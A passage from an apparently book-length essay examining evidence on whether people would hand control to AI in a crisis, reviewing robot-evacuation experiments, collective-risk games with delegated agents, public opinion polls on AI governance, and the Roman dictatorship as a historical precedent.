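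The researchers' best reply is that everyone fled or hid when the robot powered down. If the participants had treated the experiment as a joke, some would presumably have wandered about or gone to look at the fire. In the drone study, people were also less willing to change a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one, which suggests that they took even a simulated killing seriously.

These replies show that participants played along, but not that they felt they might die. People playing a video game also run from gunfire when they are alone, and they follow a character who says "come with me" because games usually reward it. Holbrook's team tried to break that expectation by letting people roam freely for two minutes, but that may be too short to undo habits learned over a lifetime of games and guided tours.

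Researchers can make the test harder. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) set out a plan to compare behaviour in the headset with behaviour in a real building. Holbrook's team was also adding a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that an injury in the simulation would hurt. If people still followed the robot when it led to pain, their assumption that they were safe would be a much weaker explanation for following it.

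Real danger could change the result in either direction, and nobody can ethically run the experiment that would show which. People who thought they might die could look harder for the exit, in which case fewer than 59% would follow. They could also panic and notice less, in which case more would.

### One instruction for one minute

Even if every participant believed that the danger was real, the experiments measured compliance rather than willingness to hand over control. People who followed a robot down a corridor were taking its advice, which gives a machine the lowest level of control, and they did not promise to follow its next instruction. Some of Robinette's volunteers questioned the robot once its directions were obviously wrong.

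The researchers had also put the robot in the building themselves and told people to go with it, while a society considering a handover would have to choose an AI and give it new powers. Experiments in which people decide in advance whether to delegate are closer to that choice. In the drone study, the participants made the final decision in every round and deferred to the robot one decision at a time. An AI that a government consulted on everything could gradually gain great influence in the same way, but the government would not have decided to hand over control, and it could still stop following the AI's advice.

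Holbrook also wants to know when people feel "no longer personally responsible because the robot is 'in charge.'" A participant who feels this way sees herself as doing more than taking advice. If such people kept obeying after the alarm stopped, or let the robot decide for others in the building, that would be evidence of something closer to a transfer of authority.

The results bear most directly on the third of the four conditions for a handover, that people see no acceptable alternative. In the virtual emergency, there was an acceptable exit a few steps away. The participants had heard that they could use any exit, and those without a working robot reached safety. Most of those with a working robot walked past the nearby exit. So people might give up control in a catastrophe even when they had an alternative to a handover, if a machine that seemed confident could keep them from looking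 for one. But the participants had only a minute in a corridor to notice an alternative, and a parliament would normally have longer.

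## Experiments on delegating decisions when everything may be lost

Economists have used the collective-risk dilemma to study decisions less rushed than whether to follow a robot out of a burning building. In this game, a group must pay in enough money or its members will probably lose everything. In some versions, each player leaves the payments to a computer program, called an agent, and cannot interfere once the game has started. Groups with agents did better than groups without them in one experiment and worse in another.

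### How the game works

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a six-player version of the collective risk dilemma in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Each player starts with 40 units of experimental money and pays 0, 2 or 4 units into the shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it holds less, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. As with climate action, players pay now to prevent a later loss, and each payment protects everybody.

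The six players have 240 units between them, so the group has to give up half. The fair way is for everyone to pay 2 units in every round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays anything, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average.

The group is therefore much better off paying, but a single player's best choice depends on the other five. If they pay a total of 100 units, her 20 units save the group, and she does better by paying. If they pay 120 without her, she can pay nothing and keep all 40 of her units. If they pay only 60, she can't save the group even with all 40, so any payment is wasted. Each player has to guess how much the others will pay.

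A group can also succeed while sharing the cost very unevenly. Suppose four players pay 2 units per round, the fifth pays 4 and the sixth pays nothing. That makes 12 units per round and exactly 120 after ten rounds. The first four keep 20 units each and the sixth keeps 40, but the fifth has nothing left, which is no better than if the group had failed. If she had paid 2 units per round like the first four, the account would have held only 100.

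Real groups often fail to reach the target. In an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, also with a 90% risk, only five of the ten groups reached it.

### Letting an agent play

In one version of the 2022 experiment, participants had to choose one of five agents to play for them. Three of the agents paid a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units). The fourth paid only if the other players had paid a total of 10 units or less in the previous round, to make up for their low payments. The fifth paid only if the other players had paid at least 10. The researchers labelled the agents with letters so that no name would make one sound kinder than another. They showed participants the full rule each agent followed, according to *Data from* (2022), the description published with the study's data.

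In another version, participants built their own agent. They set its first payment, a threshold for the other players' payments, and what it would pay when those payments were above, at or below the threshold. This allowed about 800 different agents.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents that people had chosen | 13 of 15 | 87% |
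| Six agents that people had customised | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 | 68.8% |

The apparent improvement depends on very few groups. If two more of the human groups had succeeded, their success rate would have been 83%. Counting both kinds of agent together, 20 of 23 agent groups succeeded, and if delegation made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that big about one time in six. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't assign people at random to play or to delegate. They had planned more sessions with customised agents and mixed groups, but COVID-19 prevented them.

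The agents people picked are better evidence, because 138 people made that choice. Only four of the 48 people who built an agent made one that never paid. Fifteen made one that always paid 2 units, and about 40% made one that paid to compensate for others. Participants could instead have used an agent as cover for selfishness, as people tend to do in experiments where they delegate to other people, choosing whoever will give away the least and then blaming the delegate.

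When choosing among the ready-made agents, fewer people picked the one that never paid than the researchers had predicted from how people play for themselves. Most said they wanted the group to succeed, as Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) report in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an earlier version of the study.

### Tying one's own hands

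People playing for themselves usually started by paying 2 units, but fewer did so as the game went on. Many waited to see what the others did and planned to make up any shortfall at the end, which is dangerous if everyone does the same. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think that some also felt betrayed when others paid less, and cut their own payments in response.

An agent removes both temptations. Its owner has to choose a plan before seeing what anyone else does, so she has to think about how the whole game will end. If another player then pays nothing in round four, she may be furious, but she can't change the plan. Economists call this a commitment device, an arrangement that stops a person from changing her mind later. A savings account locked until retirement is another example.

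An agent is a much weaker remedy than Hobbes's sovereign because it binds only its owner, who may have chosen an agent that pays nothing. The other players also don't know what she has chosen until they see the payments. Domingos and colleagues suggest telling players which agents the others have picked, which would make each choice more like a public pledge.

The benefit depends on players being unable to override their agents. If they could switch the agents off in round four, they could retaliate again. The same reasoning might lead a government to want a climate controller that its successors couldn't stop.

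The commitment may not have to involve a machine. In an experiment by Celso de Melo and colleagues, which the 2022 study describes, people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them than when they dealt with others directly. The researchers got the same result when they didn't mention a machine and asked people to write down in advance what they would do in each situation. If committing in advance is what helps, countries could get some of the benefit from a treaty that makes payments automatic, without giving an AI any authority.

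### When people can correct their mistakes

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) shows, in a larger experiment, what players lose by committing to their choices in advance. The 460 participants were recruited online and split into 115 groups of four. Each player again had 40 units and ten rounds, and each group had to pay 80, so a fair share was still 20.

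However, the risk of losing everything was only 50%. A player in a group that paid nothing would keep 20 units on average (half of 40), the same as in a group where everyone paid a fair share. Players therefore had much less reason to fear failure than in the 2022 experiment, where failing was five times worse than paying.

Some groups played for themselves, and others programmed agents. The researchers also gave some groups three payment options (0, 2 or 4 units) and others five (0, 1, 2, 3 or 4). Each agent had a table of responses to the others' average payment in the previous round. Its owner could add a second table for the agent to use once the shared account reached a certain level.

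With five options, 20 of the 22 groups that played for themselves (91%) reached the target, while about half of the 44 groups with agents did. With three options, the difference was not statistically significant. Across both versions, 37 of 44 groups of people (84%) succeeded in their first game, compared with 42 of 71 groups with agents (59%).

Selfish owners were not the reason the agents failed. People who delegated paid something in more of the rounds than people who did not, whichever set of options they had. With three options, their groups also paid more in total, an average of about 92 units in the first game when they needed 80. But the totals varied a lot from group to group, and the target is all or nothing. If one group pays 70 units and another pays 90, they average 80, but the first fails and the second wastes 10 units.

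Groups of people came much closer to 80 because they could watch the account and adjust. Many players paid a lot in the early rounds and less towards the end, which agents rarely did. VUB, one of the Brussels universities behind the study, published a statement titled *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially*, in which Tom Lenaerts, who led the experiment, says it is a "dangerous illusion" to think people can hand everything over to technology without any effort of their own.

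Agents seemed to help people recover from failure. After the first game, the researchers announced an unexpected second game with the same groups and let the agents' owners reprogram them. People whose agents had failed programmed them to pay more, while groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to pay even less the second time, perhaps out of resentment.

That comparison is shaky, though, because only seven of the groups that played for themselves failed the first game. The agents' owners had also seen each other's programs before the second game, so they could tell that someone who had paid little had usually programmed an agent to respond to others, not exploit them. This may have made them more forgiving, which would explain part of the difference.

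The two experiments are hard to reconcile fully because they differ in several ways. Six people may find it harder to coordinate than four, which would leave more for agents to improve. Terrucha and colleagues also suggest that a 90% risk may make people angrier at selfish players, so that they benefit more from an agent that doesn't react to provocation. If so, commitment would be most useful when the danger is greatest, which would strengthen the case for handing over control. Testing this would require varying the risk in a single experiment, with and without agents.

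In a real catastrophe, people would also be less certain about the target than the players, who know from the start that they need 80 or 120 units. Nobody knows exactly where the climate's tipping points lie, for example. A plan fixed in advance would probably miss the target by more than it does in the game, so being able to correct it would matter more.

### Choosing the wrong agent

People can also make a mistake when they choose or program an agent. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer model to compare such mistakes with those people make while playing for themselves. The main difference is that a person who delegates can go wrong only once, before the game begins, while a person playing for herself can make a mistake in any round.

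In a simplified example, six players all intend to pay 2 units in every round, and each decision has a 5% chance of going wrong. If they play the game themselves, they make 60 decisions and about three mistakes. Each mistake is equally likely to be a payment of 4, which helps the group, or a payment of 0. Since the plan reaches exactly 120 units, the group fails whenever there are more zeros than fours, which happens in about 38% of games.

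If players choose agents instead, each has a single 5% chance of picking one of the four wrong agents. When everyone else pays 2 units, two of these agents also pay 2, and a third pays 4. Only the fourth, which never pays, can make the group fail, and the chance that anyone picks it is only about 7%.

The researchers' model simulates a population in which people gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. When people who play for themselves make even a few mistakes, more of the population quickly adopts the strategy of never paying. Choosing a ready-made agent leads to more success than playing directly as long as the chance of error is below about 45%. For agents that people program themselves, the limit is about 16%, because every setting is another opportunity for error.

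But the simulated players react at most to the previous round. They don't notice in round eight that the account is 6 units behind and pay extra. The people in the 2025 experiment could do this, and it was probably their main advantage over agents. The model therefore shows that one mistake can be better than many small ones if nobody can correct any of them.

How long a mistake lasts also matters. A player who picks the wrong agent loses at most 40 units, and the game ends after ten rounds. An irreversible handover would also be a single decision, but choosing the wrong AI would affect every decision that followed.

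### Whether people want to delegate

Everyone in the groups with agents had to use one, so the success rates don't show that people would choose to delegate. After the 2022 experiment, the researchers asked these participants whether they would delegate if they played again and had a choice. Most of the 89 people who had picked a ready-made agent and answered the question said they would rather play for themselves. So did most of the 48 who had customised one, though a larger share of this group was willing to delegate again.

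Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to give up control. Boredom could also explain it, since the participants had come to play a game and instead watched a screen for ten rounds. They also may not have known they were turning down better odds, because they had seen how their own group did with agents but had never played without one.

*The intrinsic value of choice* gives clearer evidence, because its 50 participants could decide each time whether to delegate. It reports that someone who cared only about the money would have delegated half the time, but participants did so in 28.57% of cases when they stood to gain and 29.27% when they stood to lose. Overall, in at least 21 of every 100 decisions, they kept control when they could have expected to earn more by delegating. Economists call the expected earnings people give up in this way a control premium.

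The prediction assumes that the threat of loss makes people more willing to give up control. In this experiment, the threat made no measurable difference. But Terrucha and colleagues' 2024 paper cites work by Liehner and colleagues which found that people are more likely to delegate to artificial agents when there is a high risk of material loss. Both findings could be right if people treat an ordinary loss much like an ordinary gain, but become more willing to accept help when they are likely to lose a lot.

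Distrust of machines can add to the ordinary wish to stay in charge. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. People in the mixed groups of the 2022 experiment showed a related suspicion. In the groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people believed that the humans had paid more than the agents, although the agents had paid slightly more. In the successful groups, where the agents had paid about 8% more, 16 of the 33 people believed the same.

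These people seem to have expected machines to be less generous. Most couldn't tell which players were agents, so they weren't judging what the agents did. If a government relied on an AI during a disaster and the rescue failed, the public might likewise blame the AI, whether or not it was at fault.

This is very different from the fire experiments, where people followed a robot that had just got lost. A player in the game is calm, knows the rules and has a good alternative in her own judgement, while someone in a smoky corridor may not believe she has one. If that explains the difference, the reluctance to delegate seen in the laboratory would not protect people much in a crisis they felt unable to handle.

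Experience can also change how willing people are to delegate. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), a report from Terrucha's current research centre, RC Trust, describes the first results of a study she and Nils Köbis designed for 3,200 people. Participants sometimes played for themselves, sometimes had to delegate, and sometimes could choose. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing for themselves.

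The people in the 2022 experiment could not make that comparison, which may partly explain why most of them wanted to play. The newer result suggests that people would give up some control to a system they had seen serve them well. An irreversible handover would rule out that kind of trial.

### Giving an AI a goal instead of a rule

The agents in the collective-risk games are very simple. The one that pays 2 units every round is hardly an AI at all. Terrucha and Köbis also tested agents that people instructed by writing prompts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They used four other standard games:

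- In the **Dictator Game**, one person decides how much money to share with someone who has no say.
- In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, each player gains by being selfish, but both do badly if both are selfish.
- In the **Stag Hunt**, cooperation pays best, but only if the other player cooperates too.
- In the **Snowdrift Game**, each player would prefer the other to do a shared job, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone.

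People were more generous in the Dictator Game when they delegated, but they cooperated less in the other three games. The Stag Hunt is probably the closest to the collective-risk dilemma, because in both a player's contribution is wasted unless others contribute too. So the 2022 finding that agents help people cooperate may not apply even to a fairly similar game. But these are early results from a conference talk, and RC Trust's report doesn't include how large the differences were or whether the language models behaved differently from simpler agents.

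How people instruct an AI seems to strongly affect whether they cheat. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes experiments in which people could delegate a task that tempted them to cheat. About half of those who trained the AI with examples stayed honest. Between 12% and 16% stayed honest when they gave it only a broad goal, which let them benefit from cheating without asking for it. The results were very similar for people who had chosen to delegate.

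This is a problem for the prediction, because people trying to survive a catastrophe would have to give the AI a broad goal. They couldn't specify a response to every failed harvest and border dispute, and if they could, they wouldn't need the AI to make decisions. The cooperative agents of 2022 followed explicit rules that their owners had read or written, whereas "Keep as many of us alive as possible" is much closer to the instructions that made people dishonest.

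Delegation can also help people avoid responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, suggest that AI gives people an easy way to offload moral responsibility, and that others find this offloading hard to monitor. In a famine, somebody has to decide which district gets the last of the grain. An official might gladly leave that decision to an AI to escape blame, even if he believed that people could survive without the AI's help.

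### What players did not hand over

"Losing everything" in these games means losing up to 40 units that the researchers gave participants at the start. The 2022 participants were mostly university students in Brussels, and nobody's home or health depended on the result. A control premium measured with such small sums can't simply be scaled up to a catastrophe. Someone might gladly give up a tenth of her winnings to make her own choices but refuse to give up a tenth of her chance of survival to do so.

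Players also gave their agents very little power. Nobody could stop an agent once the game had begun, which puts it on the fourth rung of the ladder of control. But it did only one job, for ten rounds, following a plan its owner had approved. It couldn't take money from anyone else or change the target, and a player who delegated bound only herself.

A closer test of a handover would let the six players vote on whether to have a single AI set everyone's payments. The AI could charge each player 2 units per round and reach exactly 120 every time, with no need for trust or guesswork. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani showing that delegating to other people can also help groups coordinate in similar games.

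But the AI could also reach 120 by taking all 40 units from three players and nothing from the other three, and the group would still avoid disaster. Before voting, the players would want to know whether the AI would do this, and whether they could remove it if it did. The existing experiments never put players in that position, because no player's agent could spend another player's money.

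## What people say they would accept, and how threat changes the answer

Players in the climate games could commit only their own money to a machine. Pollsters have asked about giving an AI power over a whole country, and in some places at least half the public said yes. But when people can choose a smaller role for the AI, they tend to do so. It is much less clear how a catastrophe would change their answers.

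### An agent in one's own life

The polling company Censuswide asked 2,000 British adults how much control they would give an AI agent. According to TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI*, 34% were not comfortable giving it any, 27% wanted it to prepare things and wait for their approval, and 23% would let it do routine tasks but keep the important decisions for themselves. The remainder includes anyone who was undecided, so at most 16% were ready to give an agent high control.

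TechRadar exaggerates when it sums this up as 84% of Britons fearing to hand over too much control, because the 84% includes people who would happily leave routine jobs to an agent. Fear of catastrophe can't explain all of the reluctance. Only 19% considered AI a threat to humanity, so at least 15% of the sample refused an agent any control without believing that. Some worried that an agent might commit fraud in their name. Answers also varied a lot by age. Among people over 55, 47% would refuse an agent any control, while 20% of those aged 25 to 34 were comfortable with a high level.

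Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, asked 610 people in Italy about more serious decisions. One question supposed that an AI was consistently more accurate than an average human expert at a high-risk task. Respondents could choose from four answers:

- The AI should support people, who always have the last word and can disagree with it.
- The AI should support people, who have the last word but can disagree only if they bring solid evidence that the machine is wrong.
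- The AI should replace people in the task.
- An AI could never be that accurate.

The answer that lets people overrule the AI only with solid evidence would leave them little real control in an emergency, because an official with ten minutes to decide on an evacuation could rarely gather evidence that the AI was wrong.

In another question, people imagined that they were on trial for a crime they had not committed. They could choose to be tried by humans (a judge, a panel of judges or a jury), by an AI that calculated the probability of their guilt, or by judges or jurors who used such an AI. Milella and Cabitza report that people preferred arrangements that combined humans and AI, such as judges assisted by an AI.

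These respondents were probably friendlier to AI than most people. The researchers started with computer science students in Milan and let the questionnaire spread from there, and over 60% of respondents were under 26. They answered between November 2022 and January 2024, when AI systems were much less capable than they are now, so they might answer differently today.

People who trusted automation more were only slightly more willing to let an AI replace experts. The correlation was 0.26, which means that about 7% of the variation in willingness was associated with variation in trust. For letting an AI judge a criminal case, the correlation was 0.18, or about 3%. This is a problem for the prediction, because one of its conditions is that people believe the AI can avert the danger. Evidently someone can think that machines work well and still not want them in charge. However, trusting automation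 in general is much vaguer than believing that a particular AI can end a particular famine, and the more specific belief might have a bigger effect.

### Seats in parliament

In 2021, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an AI with access to their data, NBC Washington reported. In Europe, 51% supported the idea, as did 75% in China, while 60% of Americans opposed it. Within Europe, support was highest among younger people, at over 60% of those aged 25 to 34, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*.

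The university announced the result as *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. This goes further than the question did, since a parliament that gave some seats to an AI would still have human members, who could outvote it. The question also combined cutting the number of human members with giving seats to an AI, so respondents could not support one without the other.

The survey seems to have given people no way to say they were unsure. In Britain, 31% were in favour, and Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports 69% against, which adds up to 100%. If the researchers made everyone choose a side, part of the 51% may be people with no real opinion.

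Opinion also varied widely between countries, despite the overall European majority. Protothema reports that 56% of people in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany were opposed. If the sample was split evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, giving each national result a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Germany could therefore have had a small majority on either side.

Another answer in the same survey suggests that the 51% had more to do with politicians than with AI. Only a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or approving a visa, according to IE University. Fewer people wanted a machine to do these tasks than to make laws, even though narrow tasks with written rules should be easier to trust to a machine. Perhaps they objected less to civil servants than to politicians, or were more careful about a decision that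 would affect their own income.

### An AI in charge of public policy

The pollster Rasmussen Reports asked about something much closer to a handover in *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). It surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025, for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. While 41% would give AI government power, 49% were opposed.

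Each survey question began with a reason to be unhappy with how people run things. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording and names StoppingSocialism.com as a partner in the survey.

| Reason given in the question | Power the AI would get | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many Americans are unhappy with officials and politicians | Control of most public policy decisions | 41% | 49% |
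| Many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court | Deciding what rights people have, including speech and religion | 36% | 56% |
| Military conflicts continue around the world, including in Ukraine | Control of all the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths from war | 35% | 56% |

All three questions also contained the words "If AI continues to improve", so respondents could assume the AI would be better than any they had used. These introductions probably raised support, because they gave reasons for the proposals and none against. We don't know by how much, because no group answered the questions without them.

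The proposals were drastic. An AI would "take power away from most human lawmakers", and the AI in the last question would have more weapons than Colossus. But respondents were not told whether voters could reverse the decision, so some may have imagined a permanent ruler and others a trial that Congress could end, which would not be a handover.

Donald Kendal, who runs the Heartland centre behind the poll, thinks the supporters have given up on existing institutions. He described their thinking to Rasmussen Reports as "how could it get any worse if we were to put AI in charge?" In the decision model, this is a belief that *r*, the chance of survival with people in control, is already low, which would make a handover attractive without any new catastrophe. But Kendal is guessing, since the questions on AI didn't let people explain their answers. His institute also campaigns against big government,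 so an alarming result suits it.

### Small roles and big ones

Part of the gap between these surveys comes from the options they offered. The British respondents could choose among several levels of AI control, and few wanted the highest. The Italian respondents could choose an AI that assisted a human judge, and they liked that best. IE University and Rasmussen offered no middle option, so people who were fed up with politicians and wanted some help from AI could only say yes or no to giving it power.

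This can't be the whole explanation, because the questions were about different things, such as letting an agent spend one's own money or letting an AI vote in parliament, and the surveys took place in different countries and years. Still, the pattern fits the condition that people see no acceptable alternative, because a yes-or-no question leaves out other options. In a real crisis, whoever drafted the proposal could also leave them out.

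A poll that seems to contradict Rasmussen's also shows the effect of wording. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If that figure and Rasmussen's 41% applied to the same people, at least 21% of them would want the government to keep AI under human control and also want an AI to control most public policy.

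The two polls didn't survey exactly the same people, since Rasmussen asked only voters under 40, and a year earlier. But the age difference makes their results harder to reconcile. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 are more concerned than people over 60, yet Rasmussen found that the youngest voters were the most willing to give AI power: 40% of those aged 18 to 24 would let it control the largest militaries, compared with 30% of those aged 35 to 39.

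A person can hold both views if "human control" means being able to switch the AI off. A voter could want an AI to write the laws, which would be a very broad delegation, and still want people to be able to dismiss it. Many people may also agree to whatever sounds sensible when they hear it, including keeping AI under human control and reducing the number of people who die in wars.

### Afraid of the rescuer

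Americans have become frightened of AI itself, which might seem to rule it out as a rescuer. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, while warnings from people in the industry were in the news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

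Public First also asked whether AI developers should pause. 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits, and 22% didn't know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). At least 15% of respondents therefore saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose a pause.

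Other pollsters found more support for a pause:

- In 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It found that 69% supported the idea and 13% opposed it.
- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety.

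The apparent fall in support from nearly two-thirds in 2025 to 48% in 2026 is better explained by wording, because Politico's question gave people a reason to continue as well as a reason to pause. A drop in concern is an unlikely reason. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans the same question in June of both years, and the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 50% to 52%. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

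Fear of AI affects the prediction in two opposing ways. People who think that an AI could kill everyone must also think it is extremely capable, so they may find it easier to believe that it could stop a famine or a plague. But they doubt that it would use that ability to help them. People who think AI is mostly marketing have less reason to fear it, but also little reason to expect it to rescue them.

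In the decision model, the AI's chance of success, *s*, has two parts:

*s* = chance that the AI is able to help × chance that it does help, if able

Suppose a sceptic gives an AI a 20% chance of being able to end the crisis and a 90% chance of doing so if it can, so her *s* is 0.18. A frightened person puts these chances at 90% and 50%, so his *s* is 0.45. With the earlier figures (*r* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.6), the sceptic should keep control, because 0.18 × 0.6 is about 0.11, which is less than *r*. The frightened person should prefer an irreversible handover to keeping control for good, because 0.45 × 0.6 is 0.27, which is more than *r*. He would change his mind only if he thought the AI had less than about a 37% chance of ending the crisis if it could.

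These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a poll about fear of AI doesn't measure how many people would refuse its help. The 17% who are almost certain AI will destroy humanity would presumably refuse. It is harder to predict what people who see a moderate risk would do if they were starving.

Many people combine fear of AI with hope. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but they are also optimistic about scientific advances and want to slow AI down rather than stop it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% of Americans expect AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years and 18% a positive one. Medical research was the exception to this pessimism. People seem to hope for an AI that discovers a vaccine, which requires no authority over anyone. This doesn't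 mean they would accept an AI that ordered people to take the vaccine.

People can also say that a danger is fatal without acting as if it were. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not list AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

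They may have thought it was far off or that they could do nothing about it. Whatever the reason, answering "likely" did not mean they were under existential pressure in any useful sense. A government would be badly mistaken to rely on such a poll as evidence that the public was desperate enough to hand control to AI. The same applies to climate change if people call it an existential threat but vote according to the price of petrol.

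### What danger might do to the answers

IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) found that about 25% of respondents preferred an AI to make important decisions about running their country. In a 2021 survey, after long COVID-19 lockdowns, 51% would give AI seats in parliament. The second figure is about twice the first, but the surveys asked about different roles for AI, so comparing them doesn't show whether fear during the pandemic increased support.

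But the researchers had changed both the question and the countries. Giving AI a few seats in parliament is a smaller concession than giving it the important decisions, so more people might have accepted it even without a pandemic. The pandemic could also have raised acceptance through habit instead of fear, since people who had worked, shopped and seen their doctors through a screen for a year might find an algorithm in parliament less strange. IE University linked the results to a growing acceptance of technology after a year in lockdown, and the centre's director, Oscar Jonsson, said that people had come to rely more on digital goods.

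Rasmussen's question about armies mentions saving lives, but it got slightly less support than the question about politicians. This is weak evidence against the idea that people will give an AI anything if it promises to keep them alive, because an AI that controls all the world's main armies is more frightening than one that sets policy. Most young Americans also did not expect to die in Ukraine, so the lives saved would mostly have been other people's.

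The psychological theory of compensatory control gives a reason to expect threat to change people's answers. According to the theory, people need to feel that events are under control, though not necessarily their own. When they feel powerless, they put more faith in something outside themselves that seems to keep order, such as a government or a god. A capable AI that monitored every harvest and hospital could plausibly play the same role.

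However, the theory doesn't say that people would choose the AI over the institutions they already have, such as a government, a church or an army. If fear raised people's faith in all of these as well as in the AI, they might still prefer a president who promised to take charge.

Fear might also make people want a strong leader and obedience to rules. Kendal sees an "AI strong man mentality" in the Rasmussen results, as if a machine could satisfy that wish. The Italian study gives a small reason to doubt this. Milella and Cabitza measured respect for authority by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "all children need to learn respect for authority" and "as a soldier, I would obey an order I disagreed with". People who valued authority more were slightly less willing to let an AI judge a criminal case. The correlation was only −0.11 and did not appear reliably for other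 decisions, so it hardly proves that authoritarians dislike AI, but it suggests that people who want strong human leaders don't automatically want machines to rule.

Milella and Cabitza cite work by Schoenherr and Thomson, who found that people are more inclined to trust AI as the perceived risk of a decision increases. This agrees with the finding by Liehner and colleagues about delegation and material loss. But a decision can be high-risk without being frightening. Someone choosing a mortgage has a lot to lose, but she is not in danger and has time to think.

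### How to test it

An experiment could separate the effect of danger from people's general feelings about AI and government. It would need to assign people at random to at least four groups. Half the people would read a realistic account of an ordinary year in their country, and half would read an account of a crisis, such as a second failed harvest with six weeks of food left. Within each half, some would decide whether to give full control of food, transport and police to a committee of human experts, and the rest would decide whether to give the same powers to an AI.

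The committee is essential. Without it, a rise in support for the AI during a crisis could simply mean that frightened people want somebody to take charge. Suppose these were the results:

| | Ordinary year | Food crisis | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would give the powers to human experts | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Would give the powers to an AI | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

In this invented example, the crisis raises support for AI rule by 10 points, or two-thirds, and support for the human experts by 20 points. A newspaper could truthfully report only the first increase, but the difference between the two shows whether danger pushes people towards machines in particular. A positive difference would mean that it does, and here the difference is 10 − 20 = −10 points.

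With these percentages, such a study would need about 2,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference. That is fewer than the 3,008 voters in Jain's poll.

A few additions would make the experiment a closer test of the prediction. The researchers could tell some people that the AI's powers would end after six months and others that nobody could ever take them back, to distinguish support for temporary delegation from support for a permanent handover. They could offer some people a third option, an AI that writes the rationing plan for a human government to approve. If support for AI rule fell sharply when this option was available, the prediction would depend mostly on people not being offered it. The researchers could also ask everyone again a week later to find out how many regretted an irreversible decision once they had calmed down.

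An obvious weakness of experiments in which people read about a famine is that the participants aren't actually hungry. Researchers could partly get around this by surveying the same people regularly and waiting for a real flood or epidemic to hit some of them. They couldn't assign the disaster at random, but they could measure how each person's answers changed after it and compare that with the change among similar people elsewhere.

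Even then, the polls would record only what people say they would do. Most people would probably tell a pollster that they would never follow a robot past a safe exit towards a fire, yet most participants who received dangerous directions in the virtual-reality study did so. Holbrook's team could ask participants, before they put on the headset, what they would do, and then compare their answers with their behaviour. If the answers and behaviour differed widely, polls would be a poor guide to what the same people would agree to in a real emergency.

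## How governments have handed over power in emergencies

In real emergencies, governments have nearly always handed power to other people, and the historical record shows how often they got it back. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments also let algorithms make narrow decisions, such as which travellers to test, who could enter a shop and what grades students got.

### The Roman dictatorship

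Two consuls, elected for a year, normally led the Roman Republic. In an emergency, one of them could name a dictator, who outranked them both until he had dealt with a specific problem, such as an invasion or a revolt. The Romans also used the office for routine jobs, like holding an election while the consuls were busy. In *Dictator*, Wilson counts at least 85 uses of the office over three centuries.

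The main safeguard in Rome was that a consul named a dictator for one narrow task. A dictator named to hold an election couldn't lead an army instead. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius was made dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall to ward off a plague, but he started raising troops for a war. Other Romans forced him to resign and prosecuted him the next year.

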